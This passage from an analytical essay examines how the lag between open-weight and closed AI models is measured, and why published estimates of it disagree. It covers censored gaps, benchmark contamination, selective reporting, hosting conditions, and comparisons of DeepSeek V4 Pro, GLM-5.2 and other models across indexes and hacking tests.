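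Dropping open gaps biases the average lag downwards, because a recent target can only appear in the data if a follower matched it quickly. Without the three open gaps, the lags fall from 251 to 228 to 172 days, but this doesn't show that open-weight models are catching up faster. Kimi K3 matched all three of the remaining targets on the same day, so the later targets were bound to have shorter lags. GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the targets left out, had already gone unmatched for longer than GPT-5.3 Codex did.

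Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they use survival analysis to deal with it. An open gap then counts as "at least 180 days" and isn't thrown away. The standard Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t), the share of targets still unmatched after t days, by multiplying one factor for each day on which a match occurred:

S(t) = (1 − m₁/n₁) × (1 − m₂/n₂) × …

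Here m is the number of targets matched after exactly that many days, and n is the number that had gone at least that long without a match. Each open gap counts towards n only up to its current length.

Epoch AI's 13 record-setters include five earlier models, with waits of 130 days for o1-mini, 220 for o1, 122 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 286 for o3 and 231 for o3-pro. Claude Fable 5 leaves the calculation after 84 days without a completed wait, so 12 targets remain. The shortest completed wait is 122 days, at which point S falls to 11/12, or 92%. S falls to 83% after 130 days and drops below one half at 228 days, so the median wait is about 7.5 months.

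Without the open gaps, the median would be 224 days. Including them makes only a small difference because they were still fairly short, so they contain little information about long waits. It matters much more for judging the recent trend, where most of the targets are unmatched. The 13 targets also aren't independent, because five open-weight models account for all ten matches. The estimate is therefore less certain than a sample of 13 suggests.

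A backward-looking threshold analysis avoids comparing finished gaps with unfinished ones, but it can miss a slowdown. If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, no new thresholds would be crossed and the curve would end. Epoch AI's daily calculation would show the slowdown, because the lag it measures keeps growing until a better open-weight model arrives.

### Lucky first crossers

Any method that measures the lag up to the first matching score tends to select models that were lucky on the test. Suppose five models each have a true ability one point below a threshold, and the random error in each measured score has a standard deviation of about one point. Each model has a 16% chance of crossing the threshold, but the chance that at least one does is 58%. If one does, the threshold appears to have been reached before any model was good enough.

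A lucky score from a closed model sets the start of the lag too early and makes the lag too long, while one from an open-weight model sets the end too early and makes the lag too short. These errors cancel only if testers try similar numbers of models from each group. Benchmarks usually cover more closed models, so closed models have more chances at a lucky score, which probably lengthens the measured lag.

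A model is unlikely to be lucky on many tests at once, so an index reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the first open-weight model to pass 130 on the September index, with a score of 131.0. Its 90% interval ran from 125.3 to 132.4, so its true score may well have been below 130.

A simple check is to see when a second open-weight model crossed the same threshold. DeepSeek-V3 crossed Phi-4's threshold only two weeks after Phi-4 did, so that lag hardly depends on whether Phi-4 was lucky. For the thresholds from 125 to 150, waiting for a second open-weight model would add between 13 and 63 days to the lag. Waiting for a second closed model as well would make some of the start dates later, so the lag would usually change by less.

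## How far do contaminated and selected benchmarks distort the lag?

An index reduces the effect of one lucky score. But if a developer trains a model on the questions of every benchmark in the index, averaging can't remove the error, because all the scores are inflated.

Inflated scores distort a lag only if one group gains more from them than the other. Suppose the followers' scores are f points too high and the leaders' are l points too high, while the leaders improve by b points a month. Then

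true lag ≈ measured lag + (f − l) / b

Inflated scores distort the measured lag most on tests where the leading models have almost stopped improving. If leaked questions add five points to an open-weight model's score and two to each closed model's, the open-weight model gains a net three points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At that pace of one point a month, the three extra points would make the lag three months too short. On the newer SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month, so the same error would shorten the lag by only about 13 days.

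Four causes of misleading scores need separate checks, because each can push the lag either way.

| Cause | Effect on the open-closed lag | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test questions | Too short if open-weight models gain more, too long if closed models do | Retest on new questions of equal difficulty, or get the model to recite answers it shouldn't know |
| Training aimed at a known test | The same | Compare the score with one on an unfamiliar test in the same field |
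| Selective reporting | Too short if the follower's developer picks the results, too long if the target's does | Fix the list of tests in advance, and look for undisclosed submissions |
| Unequal test conditions | Too long if the open-weight model runs on a faulty host or in unsuitable software, too short if only its developer tunes the set-up | Repeat the same test with other hosts and software |

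### Leaked questions

The clearest evidence of contamination in 2024 came from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, by Zhang, Da and colleagues, which retested models on 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, commissioned to mirror a popular public test called GSM8k. People wrote the problems without help from a language model. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new test was no harder. Yet some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on it. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

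Most of the models whose accuracy dropped were open-weight, so a lag measured on GSM8k at that time would have been too short. But openness may not have been the reason. Mistral Large, the company's strongest model, was the only Mistral model with no sign of the problem. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had kept the test out of only that model's training data. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. The weaker models had also learned to do more than recall answers. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems.

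In two 2026 studies, researchers leaked test material on purpose to measure the effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch and mixed up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test into the training text. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the models began to get nearly everything right. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because the models had memorised the solutions as text. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, also disrupted that memory and cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

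These models had at most 344 million weights, about 2,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-R1, so the number of copies needed may be quite different for a large model. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a leak has less effect when a model trains on more fresh text. Developers of open-weight models now use far more text per weight than they did in 2022, so any given number of copies should matter less.

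Rewording had a different effect in *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026). The tasks were short programming problems that each listed four possible values. Only a private register showed which value was correct, so a model that hadn't seen the register could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one version had seen the answer and the other hadn't. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from about 25%. Rewording the task left almost all of that gain, and restructuring it left 2.8 to 5.6 points.

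The difference probably comes from what leaked. A memorised solution to a maths problem is useless once the numbers change, but a fact, such as which value belongs to which task, stays useful however the question is phrased. A reworded benchmark can therefore detect memorised solutions but miss leaked facts. An analyst also can't subtract a standard correction, because in Singh's experiment the gain for one combination of model and task type was three times the gain for another.

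Closed models have seen test questions too. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns per task, to test whether they could supply details missing from the task description. Each model reproduced the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini supplied details of the fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's ID.

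Such knowledge helps most at the top of the scale. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Many of the flawed tasks require something the description never mentions, such as a particular function name, so a correct fix can fail. A model that failed every flawed task and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the leading models were already at 80.9%. Differences between models at that level may partly reflect how many of the answers each had seen.

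OpenAI's audit covered no open-weight models, so it doesn't show which way leaks move the lag on SWE-bench Verified. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) covered two closed models and four open-weight ones. Its text-matching check flagged 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and put the resulting gain at three to five percentage points depending on the subject. But 13.8% is the share of questions flagged, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's models had gained more from them than OpenAI's.

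Outsiders would struggle to measure contamination because most developers keep their training data private. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which is to check whether the model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the text of the test questions. For modern models the signal is often weak, and small changes of wording can change the result. The test is also easier to run on open-weight models, since anyone can run them and record the probability of each word. A search may well find more contamination in open-weight models even if closed models have just as much.

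### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score without leaked questions, by training the model on thousands of similar tasks. The model gains a real skill, but a narrower one than a reader would infer from the score. A retest like GSM1k can't detect this, because its questions were designed to resemble the old ones. A test in the same field with an unfamiliar format would detect it.

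The best measurement of the effect comes from the voting site Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts similar to those that Arena users write. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when the mixture contained no Arena data and 49.9% when it contained 70% Arena data.

Developers of closed models had much more of that data. A developer receives prompts and votes from the comparisons its models take part in, and the site showed closed models more often and retired open ones more readily. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of the data went to them, with Google and OpenAI getting about a fifth each. The 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. This bias favours closed models on the Arena and makes the lag look too long. Along with the tuning for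 benchmarks that Epoch AI suspected, it may be one reason why models small enough to run on a gaming card lagged so much further behind on the Arena than on other tests.

Ordinary public benchmarks are probably biased in favour of open-weight models. Lambert, an experienced model builder who generally supports open models, argues that the leading American companies know better which abilities matter in practice, and that public tests are easier to overfit. He mentions numerous complaints that Alibaba had trained its Qwen 3.5 model for benchmarks, but complaints from users are hard to convert into months of lag.

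Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without changing its weights. According to *LLM Olympiad* (2026), closely watched public benchmarks encourage developers to keep adjusting their prompts and settings, and even the order of the worked examples in a prompt can change the result. A developer who tries fifty prompts on the public questions and keeps the best one has fitted the prompt to the test. Others who download the model won't get the same score without that prompt.

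### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can also mislead with accurate scores by publishing only the good ones. Chatbot Arena allowed selected developers to test variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also tested many variants privately.

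The selection alone raises the score. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of ten points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high, or two standard deviations. Frontier models were gaining about 80 points a year on the Arena in 2025, so 20 points would equal three months of progress. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine, but this assumes that the public gets the winning variant, which the site didn't guarantee.

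Llama 4 was open-weight, so Meta's choice of variant made the open-closed lag look shorter. When OpenAI or Google publishes the best of several variants, the lag looks longer. Singh, Nan and colleagues discovered this practice partly by collecting comparisons from the Arena and identifying models under private aliases. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently, so that developers can't publish only their best.

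Choosing which tests to report has a similar effect to choosing the variant. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. If winning on most tests counts as a match, K3 had already caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol on the day it was announced. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, K3 was 4.7 months behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. This can happen without Moonshot hiding anything, because developers naturally report the tests they have worked on, and their models usually do well on those.

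### Public tests and private tests

If leaks and test-directed training make open-weight models look better, the lag should be longer on tests whose questions are private. The WeirdML team found this pattern in its May 2026 LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The estimates are based on about 110 data points, each a lag at one score threshold.

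Not all of the four-month difference between the midpoints comes from leaked questions or training for the test, because the two sets of tests also differ in who ran them. One independent tester had run every model on only three of the nine public benchmarks (GPQA Diamond and two maths tests). On some others, developers reported many of the scores themselves, including about 70% of those on GSM8k. Selective reporting could therefore be part of the reason the lag is shorter on public tests.

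The tests also cover different skills. Reasoning puzzles had the longest lag of any category, and all three of the puzzle tests were private. If open-weight models are worse at puzzles, the lag on private tests would be longer even without any leaked questions.

The private tests are not entirely private either. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have run their "semi-private" questions through closed developers' APIs. These two families make up four of the eight private benchmarks. If this exposure helped closed models, they reached each score earlier than they should have, and the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long. The problem is hard to avoid because a tester can run an open-weight model offline, but can test a closed model only by sending the questions to its developer. Zhang and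 colleagues, who faced the same problem with GSM1k, thought developers were unlikely to train on the questions sent to them, but held some back as a precaution.

The WeirdML team also had Claude Opus 4.7 decide which data points to discard because an untested model would probably have reached the score first. The team overruled it several times, always to include a point it had rejected. Opus 4.7 is a closed model from one of the companies under comparison, though I know of no sign that this affected its decisions, and the team published its reasons for each one.

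Most of these problems widen the gap between the two figures, so four months probably overstates the effect of leaked questions and test-directed training. But the team suspects that developers also train, though less heavily, on the kinds of task that private tests contain, which would narrow the gap. In that case, the lag in everyday work would be longer than even eight to ten months. The team offers this as speculation, reasoning that the large closed developers have more business customers to learn from and less reason to chase benchmark scores.

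A single private benchmark such as WeirdML can show a much longer lag than public ones. DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched o1 on most of DeepSeek's tests 46 days after o1's release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that neither R1 nor any later open-weight model had caught up with o1 on WeirdML after 11 months. However, WeirdML has only 19 tasks, and its creators called their conclusions tentative.

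### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight?

CAISI made a similar comparison for a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Based on the benchmark results DeepSeek released with the model, CAISI judged V4 to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's table, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's own technical report, puts the model about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. In the table, V4 is ahead of Opus 4.6 on eight of the 21 tests with scores for both models, and ahead of GPT-5.4 on six of 17, with one tie.

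CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop tests V4 did well on. CAISI describes two of the nine tests in its main comparison as held-out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating command-line programs between programming languages. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles. The table gives CAISI's scores in per cent.

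| Test | Held out? | In DeepSeek's table? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | Yes | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | No | Yes | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | No | No | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | No | No | 97 | 92 | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | No | No | 96 | 95 | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | No | No | 96 | 94 | +2 |
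| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | No | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | No | 44 | 60 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Yes | No | 46 | 63 | −17 |

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in CAISI's comparison, scored 78% on PortBench and 79% on ARC-AGI-2.

Either contamination or selection could explain the six-month difference between the two estimates. DeepSeek chose the tests in its own table and could have seen their questions, but neither was true of PortBench, where V4 did worse.

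V4 did better than Opus 4.6 on four of the five tests that DeepSeek left out of its table and CAISI did not hold back. It fell behind only on the hacking test. If DeepSeek had mainly picked favourable tests, V4 should have done worse than Opus 4.6 on these five, so the result counts against selection as the main explanation. It doesn't prove contamination, because the four tests where V4 did better are all in science and maths, which may be its best fields.

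Software is the only field with both a public and a held-out test. Opus leads V4 by five points on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and by 16 on the held-out one, PortBench. Points exaggerate the contrast, since a gap in the middle of the scale means less than the same gap near the top. Opus's odds of success are 1.3 times V4's on the public test and 1.9 times V4's on the held-out one. V4 therefore does look worse on unseen software tasks, but porting a whole program is also a different job from fixing a bug. A new set of bug-fixing tasks built the way GSM1k was would be a cleaner test.

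### Objections to CAISI's result

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that three tests explain the large gap between V4 and the American models: the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's scores support this, since V4 averages slightly more than Opus 4.6 across the other six tests. But most of those six no longer separate strong models. V4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored 90% or more on GPQA Diamond and the three maths tests. Tests on which the leaders can still improve will inevitably have more influence on the gap, and leaving out the three hard tests would mostly hide the differences between models. Still, this reliance on three tests makes the eight-month figure less certain than it looks. CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points on its scale, doesn't cover the possibility that a different hacking or puzzle test would have given a different answer.

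They also object that CAISI ran V4 on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest with its statistical model. That is a legitimate use of item response theory, but it adds error to a score that makes up a fifth of the total. Even if V4 had matched Opus 4.6 at 46%, it would have been 25 points behind GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI scored the answers differently from the public leaderboard. It used the same method for every model, so the comparison between them is sound, but its 46% isn't comparable with a leaderboard score.

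The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steadier gap. The suspicion has some basis, since NIST's September 2025 announcement of an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that American AI "dominates". CAISI would have difficulty skewing its scores on public tests to suit an agenda, because anyone can download V4 and repeat the tests. Outsiders can't check the PortBench scores this way because they can't see the benchmark's questions.

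An evaluator that fixes its tests in advance can't choose them based on the new model's results, but it can still choose them based on the results of earlier models. NIST reported in that announcement that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in software engineering and hacking. CAISI therefore knew about these weaknesses when it evaluated V4, and it gave those two fields 40% of the weight. A government has good reasons to care about hacking, and there is no evidence that CAISI chose the weights to make V4 look bad.

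CAISI does select results in one chart, which contrasts DeepSeek's tests with tests from CAISI's list "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". Readers who see only this chart will get an exaggerated impression of the lag. The selection doesn't affect the eight-month estimate, which CAISI calculated from the full list.

### When open-weight models look worse than they are

Test conditions can also put open-weight models at a disadvantage. A closed model normally runs on its developer's own service, set up by people who know it well. An open-weight model may be run by any of a dozen hosting companies, and a small mistake in the software can lower its scores without causing an obvious failure.

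Poor hosting is especially likely to affect private tests. The WeirdML team, METR (which measures how long a task AI models can complete) and Epoch AI all run open Chinese models through outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions. This protects the test, but if the host runs the model badly, the measured lag is too long. Some of the difference between public and private tests may therefore come from hosting. The WeirdML team says that comparing several hosts can reveal the problem, but that a slight loss of quality is hard to rule out. The developer's own service may also run the model badly. Lambert notes that errors on Alibaba's API may have caused some of Qwen 3.5's odd behaviour.

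CAISI avoided outside hosts by running V4 on rented processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check the installation, it repeated GPQA Diamond and got 90%, close to the 90.1% DeepSeek reported. The close match makes a serious hosting fault unlikely, at least for short questions. It is weaker evidence about agent tasks that take hundreds of steps, where the effects of a fault could build up unnoticed.

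On SWE-bench Verified, which does require an agent, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, its agent software and its limit on the amount of text. V4's score fell by 6.6 points under CAISI's conditions, while Opus 4.6's fell by 1.8, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79%. An equal drop for every model wouldn't change the lag, but an unequal one can.

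That difference of almost five points would amount to about five months of progress at the leaders' pace on SWE-bench Verified at the time. It need not mean that CAISI treated V4 unfairly, because *DeepSeek-V4* says that the company used its own agent software, which it may have tuned to the model or the test. CAISI's setup may have understated V4's ability, DeepSeek's may have overstated it, or both. Running both models in both sets of software could show how much each contributed.

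Brand and Lambert go further, arguing that a fair comparison should let each model use the programming tool and prompts that suit it. Developers train their models to work in particular tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. CAISI instead gave every model the same simple agent, which makes the conditions equal but suits some models better than others. Brand and Lambert's approach is more useful for someone choosing a model, because nobody has to use CAISI's agent. But it also gives developers more opportunities to tune the set-up to the benchmark, so the tester would have to keep the questions private and allow every model the same amount of preparation.

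Better tools might not shorten the lag at all, because they could raise the closed models' scores too. Brand and Lambert disagree about the size of the closed models' real lead, which Brand thinks is smaller.

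## Why do published lags between open and closed models disagree?

Published lags differ mainly because they are based on tests of different abilities, and open-weight models are further behind closed ones in some abilities than in others. Differences in how analysts match models and combine scores explain much of the rest. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, it was about two months behind on one general index and about eight months behind on a US government agency's tests.

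### Thirteen estimates

Most of the estimates in the table below compare open-weight models with closed ones, but Epoch AI's seven-month figure compares all Chinese models with all American ones, whether or not anyone can download them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a slightly different set of tests from its earlier V4 Pro evaluation. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which rated models by their time horizon, meaning how long the hacking tasks they can complete would take a human.

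| Source | Lag | Groups compared | Dates | Match rule | Tests | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months | Open-weight, all models | Releases, averaged over time | Same index score | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 |
| Epoch AI, on China | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Chinese, American | Releases | Same index score | ECI | Since 2023 |
| CAISI, on V4 Pro | 8 months | Chinese, American | V4 Pro's release, back to the American trend line | Same fitted ability | Nine main benchmarks in five fields | April 2026 |
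| The Decoder, on Lyptus | 5.7 months | Open, closed | Releases | Same time horizon | 291 hacking tasks | Up to early 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models*, May 2026 | 4–6 months (public tests), 8–10 (private) | Open-weight, closed | Releases | Same score threshold on one test | 17 benchmarks | May 2026 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | Open-weight, all models | Releases, averaged over days | Same index score or a near tie | ECI | January to May 2026 |
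| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | 3.4 months | Open-weight, closed | Releases | Equal or higher score | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | June 2026 |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About 6 months, or 4 for hacking | Chinese, American | Releases | Most similar American model | Nine main benchmarks in four fields | June 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | Open-weight, closed | Releases | Similar performance | Short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks | April to June 2026 |
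| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | 4.8 or 6 months | Open-weight, first closed models of an era | Releases | Higher composite score | Four tests of agent work | November 2025 to June 2026 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Open-weight, closed | Fitted trends | Same time horizon | METR's tasks | Up to September 2026 |
| Barry, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Open-weight, closed | Back from GLM-5.3 | Same index score | Cyber version of ECI | October 2026 |
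| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days | Open-weight, public closed | Closed release to 3 December | Equal or higher score | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 |

Published lags differ much more in the tests they use than in the dates they count between. The headline figures from general indexes are mostly three or four months, while hacking tests give four to seven months and private tests give eight to ten. Nearly everyone counts from one release to another, so the choice of dates explains little of the disagreement.

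Some of the estimates are for different models. The June 2026 estimate of 3.4 months is for GLM-5.2 and the December estimate of 93 days is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so both can be right.

### Does it matter that some estimates compare countries?

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average. Its October 2025 estimate of the lag for open-weight models was less than half as long, though it used the same index and covered a largely overlapping period.

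The choice of groups can't explain all of the disagreement. On ECI, the best open-weight model has been Chinese since R1 came out in January 2025. While that holds, China's lag can't be longer than the open-weight lag under the same match rule, because the Chinese group includes the open-weight leader and may include a better closed model. Closed Chinese models made little difference in 2025. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.28 in September, and its open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored 145.26 in July.

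The measurement method probably matters more. By the end of 2025, Chinese open-weight models had reached ECI scores of 125, 130, 135, 140 and 145. On the September 2026 index, they reached these scores between 4.3 and 14.8 months after the first American model did, with an average lag of 7.5 months. Epoch AI's figures are similar, with an average of seven months and a range of four to 14.

The seven-month figure therefore looks like an average of threshold lags. The three-month figure is an average of frontier lags, which are usually shorter, and it probably also counts near ties.

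CAISI also compares countries. This makes no difference for V4 Pro, because CAISI matched that Chinese open-weight model with a closed American one. It would matter for Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released on 1 December 2026. An open-closed estimate counts Ergo as a follower, while a comparison between countries puts it on the leading side because it is American.

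### One model, from two months to eight

Comparing lags for the same open model removes some of these differences. The table shows the lags for V4 Pro, and for GLM-5.2 as a check, along with the closed model that each tester or index rated about as capable.

| Measure | V4 Pro (24 April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
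| ECI | — | 6.9 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5.0 months (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.3 months (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| CAISI, hacking | — | 4.3 months (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | About 7 months or more (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 6.7 months (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| CAISI, all fields | 8.5 months (GPT-5) | 6.1 months (GPT-5.2) |

Every lag in the V4 Pro column ends on 24 April and starts with the release of a closed American model, so neither dates nor groups can explain the differences among these lags.

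The effect of the choice of tests on the measured lag is easiest to see in AISI's results, because the tester and the model stay the same. Its short tasks each test a single skill, such as reverse engineering or breaking into websites. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5.

The long test in AISI's main example is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. V4 Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. A closed model older than Sonnet 4.5 may have got as far as V4 Pro, so the lag on this test is at least seven months, which is at or beyond the upper end of AISI's published range of four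 to seven months.

Switching from short to long tasks adds about two months or more. AISI considers the long result weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. One possible cause is V4 Pro's handling of long texts. On a test listed by Mozilla, which involves finding several facts in a million tokens, V4 Pro scored 41% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

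AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens, but at list prices a 100-million-token run cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5. An attacker with $85 could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra runs would help only if V4 Pro sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls. The lag at equal cost could therefore be shorter than the lag AISI reported, but AISI's published averages don't show by how much.

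The six-month gap between yaroslavvb's figure and CAISI's comes from two disagreements of about equal size. The first is about how the older closed models compare with each other. yaroslavvb matched V4 Pro to Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, as the first closed model to score at least as high as V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. On ECI, however, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores higher than Sonnet 4.6 (153.5 to 152.6). If V4 Pro were exactly as good as Sonnet 4.6, it would therefore be 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 5.2 months behind on ECI.

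The remaining 3.3 months come from a disagreement about how good V4 Pro is. CAISI judged it about as good as GPT-5. GPT-5 scored only 2.6 points below Sonnet 4.6 on ECI, and Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for GPT-5 alone is 11 points wide. Several closed models with similar scores came out over those months, so analysts can broadly agree about a model's ability and still publish very different lags.

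The two indexes score GLM-5.2 differently. yaroslavvb matched it to GPT-5.4, which gave a lag of 3.4 months. On ECI, GLM-5.2 scored below GPT-5.4 and was 6.9 months behind. A model that equaled GPT-5.4 on ECI would have been 3.8 months behind, so most of the difference comes from GLM-5.2's lower score. The dates and the match rule are the same for both indexes, so the choice of index alone doubled the lag.

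Artificial Analysis includes tests such as GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and Terminal-Bench (jobs done through a computer's command line). CAISI's suite gave 60% of the weight to hacking, software and abstract puzzles, V4 Pro's weakest fields. This difference in tests probably accounts for much of the 3.3 months. Separating the effect of the tests from that of CAISI's software would require running V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis tests under CAISI's conditions.

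Who runs the test seems to matter less, at least for hacking. AISI used outside hosts for the open-weight models and did no special tuning, which it thinks slightly understated their ability. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented and used different hacking tests. Both found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. One agreement could be luck, but large errors in hosting or software would probably have led the two testers to match GLM-5.2 to different models.

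Published lags can disagree because they are measured at different score levels, even on the same benchmark. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models* calculated that a new V4 Pro result would come five months after closed models had crossed the highest thresholds it reached, and eight or nine months after they had crossed the lower ones. A member of the team agreed. The lags are longer at the lower thresholds because closed models had crossed those earlier, and no open-weight model had crossed them before V4 Pro.

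Developers' claims imply shorter lags than most independent tests do. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. But on its private software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's overall lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June, but a change of tests may well explain part of the drop, so it isn't good evidence that open-weight models were catching up. The GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest fields, and added a hacking test called ExploitBench. On the other eight benchmarks, CAISI lists scores for both models. GLM-5.2 leads by seven points on the older hacking test, where CAISI had estimated part of V4 Pro's result, and the two are within about two points of each other on the other seven. Those scores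 don't suggest a difference between the models as large as the four months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

### The lag in hacking

The estimates for hacking are closer together, at four to seven months, but they use quite different rules. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ask whether a model can build a sophisticated, complete attack on its own. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first such model five months earlier, and they conclude that GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability. Matching the kind of ability is a looser rule than matching a score. Barry compared scores on the cyber version of ECI and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

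The choice of target also affects the measured lag. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so Raschka's rule, which counts only publicly available closed models, would have excluded it as a target then.

Two models can have the same kind of ability but score far apart, as CAISI's ExploitBench results show. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with partial credit for 16 kinds of progress. Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the credit, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI later measured 32% for Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 had passed that level by 23 April 2026, 95 days before K3's weights came out, so K3 was at least three months behind on this test. The lag may be longer, because an earlier closed model could also have scored 32%.

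The number of tokens a model may use can matter more than the lag itself. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, a 3.4-fold increase. Lyptus found that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were worth

5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) = 10 months

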